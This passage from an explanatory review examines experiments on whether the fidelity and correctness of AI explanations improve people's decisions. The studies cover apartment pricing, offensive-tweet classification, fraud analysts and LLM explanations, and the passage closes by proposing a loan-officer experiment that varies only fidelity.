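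Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't get the message, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

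These participants were not property experts, and the findings on mistakes come from only a few unusual apartments. Still, the experiments show that perfect fidelity is not enough to improve decisions. They can't show how much fidelity contributes, because no participant saw an inaccurate explanation.

### Experiments that varied the accuracy of explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, showed people inaccurate explanations. They recruited 327 people and kept 286 valid responses. Each participant marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, then marked them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group.

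Some groups also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The high-fidelity version highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output. Given only those words, the classifier chose the same label as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time. The low-fidelity version highlighted random words, which produced the same label 72% to 77% of the time. The table below shows the results for the most accurate classifier. The last two columns give the share of opportunities in which people changed their answer to match the classifier's.

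| Explanation | Self-reported trust | Changed a wrong answer to a right one | Changed a right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Low fidelity | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

People who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. High-fidelity explanations made people more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong. The 36% figure is uncertain because a classifier that is right 97% of the time gives each person only about one chance to be misled. With the classifier that was right 76% of the time, people in all three groups changed a similar share of their right answers to wrong ones, between 11% and 13%.

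These figures give some support to fidelity. With both useful classifiers, people corrected more of their own mistakes when they saw high-fidelity explanations than when they saw random words. With the 76% classifier, though, they corrected the most with no explanation at all (33%, against 27% with high-fidelity explanations and 19% with random words). Papenmeier and colleagues describe this behavioural measure as ambiguous and highly variable, so any single figure is weak evidence.

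The most careful recent experiment, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the band in the right place, and the others saw it shifted to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for another 20.

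| Correctness of the explanation | People | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two worst explanations learned almost nothing. Their scores were 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points (0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations) below those of people with correct explanations, which are large effects. The drop of 6.6 points between 100% and 85% is harder to interpret, because the true difference could range from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

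Correct explanations did not work for everyone either. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and 11 of those 23 could not say what the AI was looking for. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and with the worst explanations 37% agreed, even though their predictions were about as accurate as guesses.

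This is good evidence that people need accurate explanations to predict a model's behaviour. But "correctness" here means that the explanation points to the right part of the input, which is faithfulness, not fidelity. Nobody knows how large a fall in R squared would correspond to a band shifted by 30%. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the participants had none to catch and no decisions of their own to make.

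Baer and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which people did make decisions. Wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds and architectural styles with AI help. Those experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, while a bank is more likely to choose between explanations with fidelities of 0.85 and 0.95.

### Fraud analysts with real transactions

Professionals might use explanations better than online volunteers. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three fraud analysts reviewing purchases at an online shop. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with a model's fraud score added, and finally with an explanation listing six features as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a tool for models built from decision trees. The researchers used LIME's own fidelity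 score to help choose its settings, and found that only changing the number of samples improved the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraudulent purchases made up 15% of the samples, the real rate, rather than half as in the first study. The analysts could also refer suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers estimated how much revenue the shop would lose instead of relying on accuracy. They assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its price and blocking an honest one cost 0.8 times its price.

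| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
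| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2021 the explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they saw the score. That improvement was not statistically significant, and it didn't reappear in the second study, in 2022. Compared with the score alone, no explanation method in that study significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, but the explanations taken together made the analysts slower.

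The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they caught 38.7% of the frauds instead of 49.3%. A company that looked only at accuracy could have picked the explanation that cost it the most, although the differences may be due to chance.

The last two rows come closest to testing how fidelity affects professional decisions. Some explanations listed six features at random, and others listed useless ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they reported much less confidence in their decisions than with the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the score, but their decisions were no better with LIME.

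The quality of an explanation may still make a difference to fraud analysts. Only three took part, and they saw the explanations in a fixed order with the meaningless ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations. With 500 cases per condition and an accuracy of around 82%, the study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

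A larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), has since found much the same thing. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to compare eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when they remove it. The screen was the same for all eight. No version significantly changed the odds of a correct decision, which were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. Three versions raised the odds of higher reported confidence by a factor of about 1.5. The error in the model's score affected the analysts' accuracy far more than any explanation did.

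The results are still too uncertain to rule out a useful effect. For the most promising version, the odds of a correct decision could have fallen by about a fifth or risen by about three quarters. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether standard quality scores predict how people respond to an explanation. One score measures faithfulness by how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed. None of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. But the researchers did not test whether the scores predict correct decisions, which is what a bank would most want to know.

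### Following the model more, right or wrong

Recent experiments suggest that explanations written by language models can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions, partly because the explanations also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more accurate when the model's answer was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect. People who saw an explanation were right 78.2% of the time when the model's answer was correct and 17.2% of the time when it was incorrect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on the AI largely when its prediction was wrong, and that accuracy did not meaningfully change.

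Some results are positive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase. The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These experiments compared having an explanation with having none, so they cannot show whether a more accurate explanation would have helped more.

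An explanation that makes people follow the model more often will improve decisions when the model is usually right and they are usually wrong. That benefit doesn't depend on the explanation's content. An officer who agrees with the model more often because the screen shows three reasons could do just as well with three random ones. Fidelity itself matters only if the officer follows the model more when its reasons are good and less when they are bad.

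### Could the display or the task hide the benefit?

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply to these disappointing results that a faithful explanation may contain useful information that a badly designed screen hides. In the apartment experiments, a single message removed the harm that the formula did. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 people described only the coloured band, not the line underneath it, when asked about the AI's rule. They may not have understood what the band was for. The fraud analysts said in interviews that the explanations drew their attention to relevant parts of a transaction, but that they wanted other information as well.

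The task can also leave too little room for an explanation to improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure that room by imagining an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how every detail in a case file relates to the outcome. They compare how well this person would do with and without the file. The difference is the most that any explanation could improve the decisions of someone who has only the file.

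They also prove that an explanation would not help an ideal decision maker. Software computes the explanation from the file and the model's prediction, so it can't add any information about the outcome to what they already contain. Real people do not use everything in a file, and an explanation can help by directing them to what they have missed. At most, it can raise their decisions to the best they could make with the same information.

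Suppose 92% of a bank's applicants would repay, so an officer who approved everyone would be right 92% of the time. If officers who see the model's score are already right 93% of the time, and perfect use of the files would raise that to 94%, an explanation can add at most one percentage point. An experiment would need about 9,500 decisions in each group to detect a gain that small reliably, so a typical study would find no benefit, however faithful the explanations were.

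Other tasks leave more room for information to improve decisions. For a decision about invasive biopsies based on hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated that using the patient's information perfectly would improve the outcome by about 25% over ignoring it. They found that the explanations alone conveyed only a small part of that information, and that LIME and SHAP conveyed less than examples of similar patients did.

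So a study that finds no benefit is convincing only if explanations could have improved decisions on its task, and most of the studies above did not measure this in advance. But the reply also weakens the case for relying on fidelity. If an explanation helps only with the right display, the right task and a reader who understands the format, a fidelity score of 0.95 is not enough to show that a bank's officers will decide better. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. Those explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall, and poor displays and easy tasks are unlikely to account for all of that.

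### An experiment that varies only fidelity

None of the experiments above varied only the local fidelity of a surrogate and then measured how well professionals decided. A direct test would give loan officers past applications whose outcomes are known. Officers would see each application with the model's prediction and a three-feature explanation, all in the same layout. The explanations would differ in their R squared on fresh samples of similar real applicants, perhaps 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. Another group would see no explanation.

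Holding everything else fixed is difficult because a less accurate explanation usually names different features, and some features sound more convincing than others. The researchers could ask other loan officers to rate how plausible each explanation sounds, without showing them the model, and then use only sets of explanations with similar ratings. They should also include explanations that have high fidelity but name the wrong one of two correlated features. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a benefit came from matching the model's outputs or from naming the features the model actually uses.

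The study must include a fair number of cases where the model is wrong. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would also work here. If officers with the better explanations overrule more of the model's mistakes without overruling more of its correct predictions, their trust is warranted. If they simply agree with it more often, higher fidelity has only made them more comfortable with the model.

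The study would need about 1,250 decisions in each group to detect an improvement from 70% to 75% in correct decisions. It would need more if each officer makes many of them, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Lending may not be the best place to start, because a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot tell which of its refusals were mistakes. A hospital that later establishes what every patient had, whatever the doctor first decided, could count both missed and false diagnoses.
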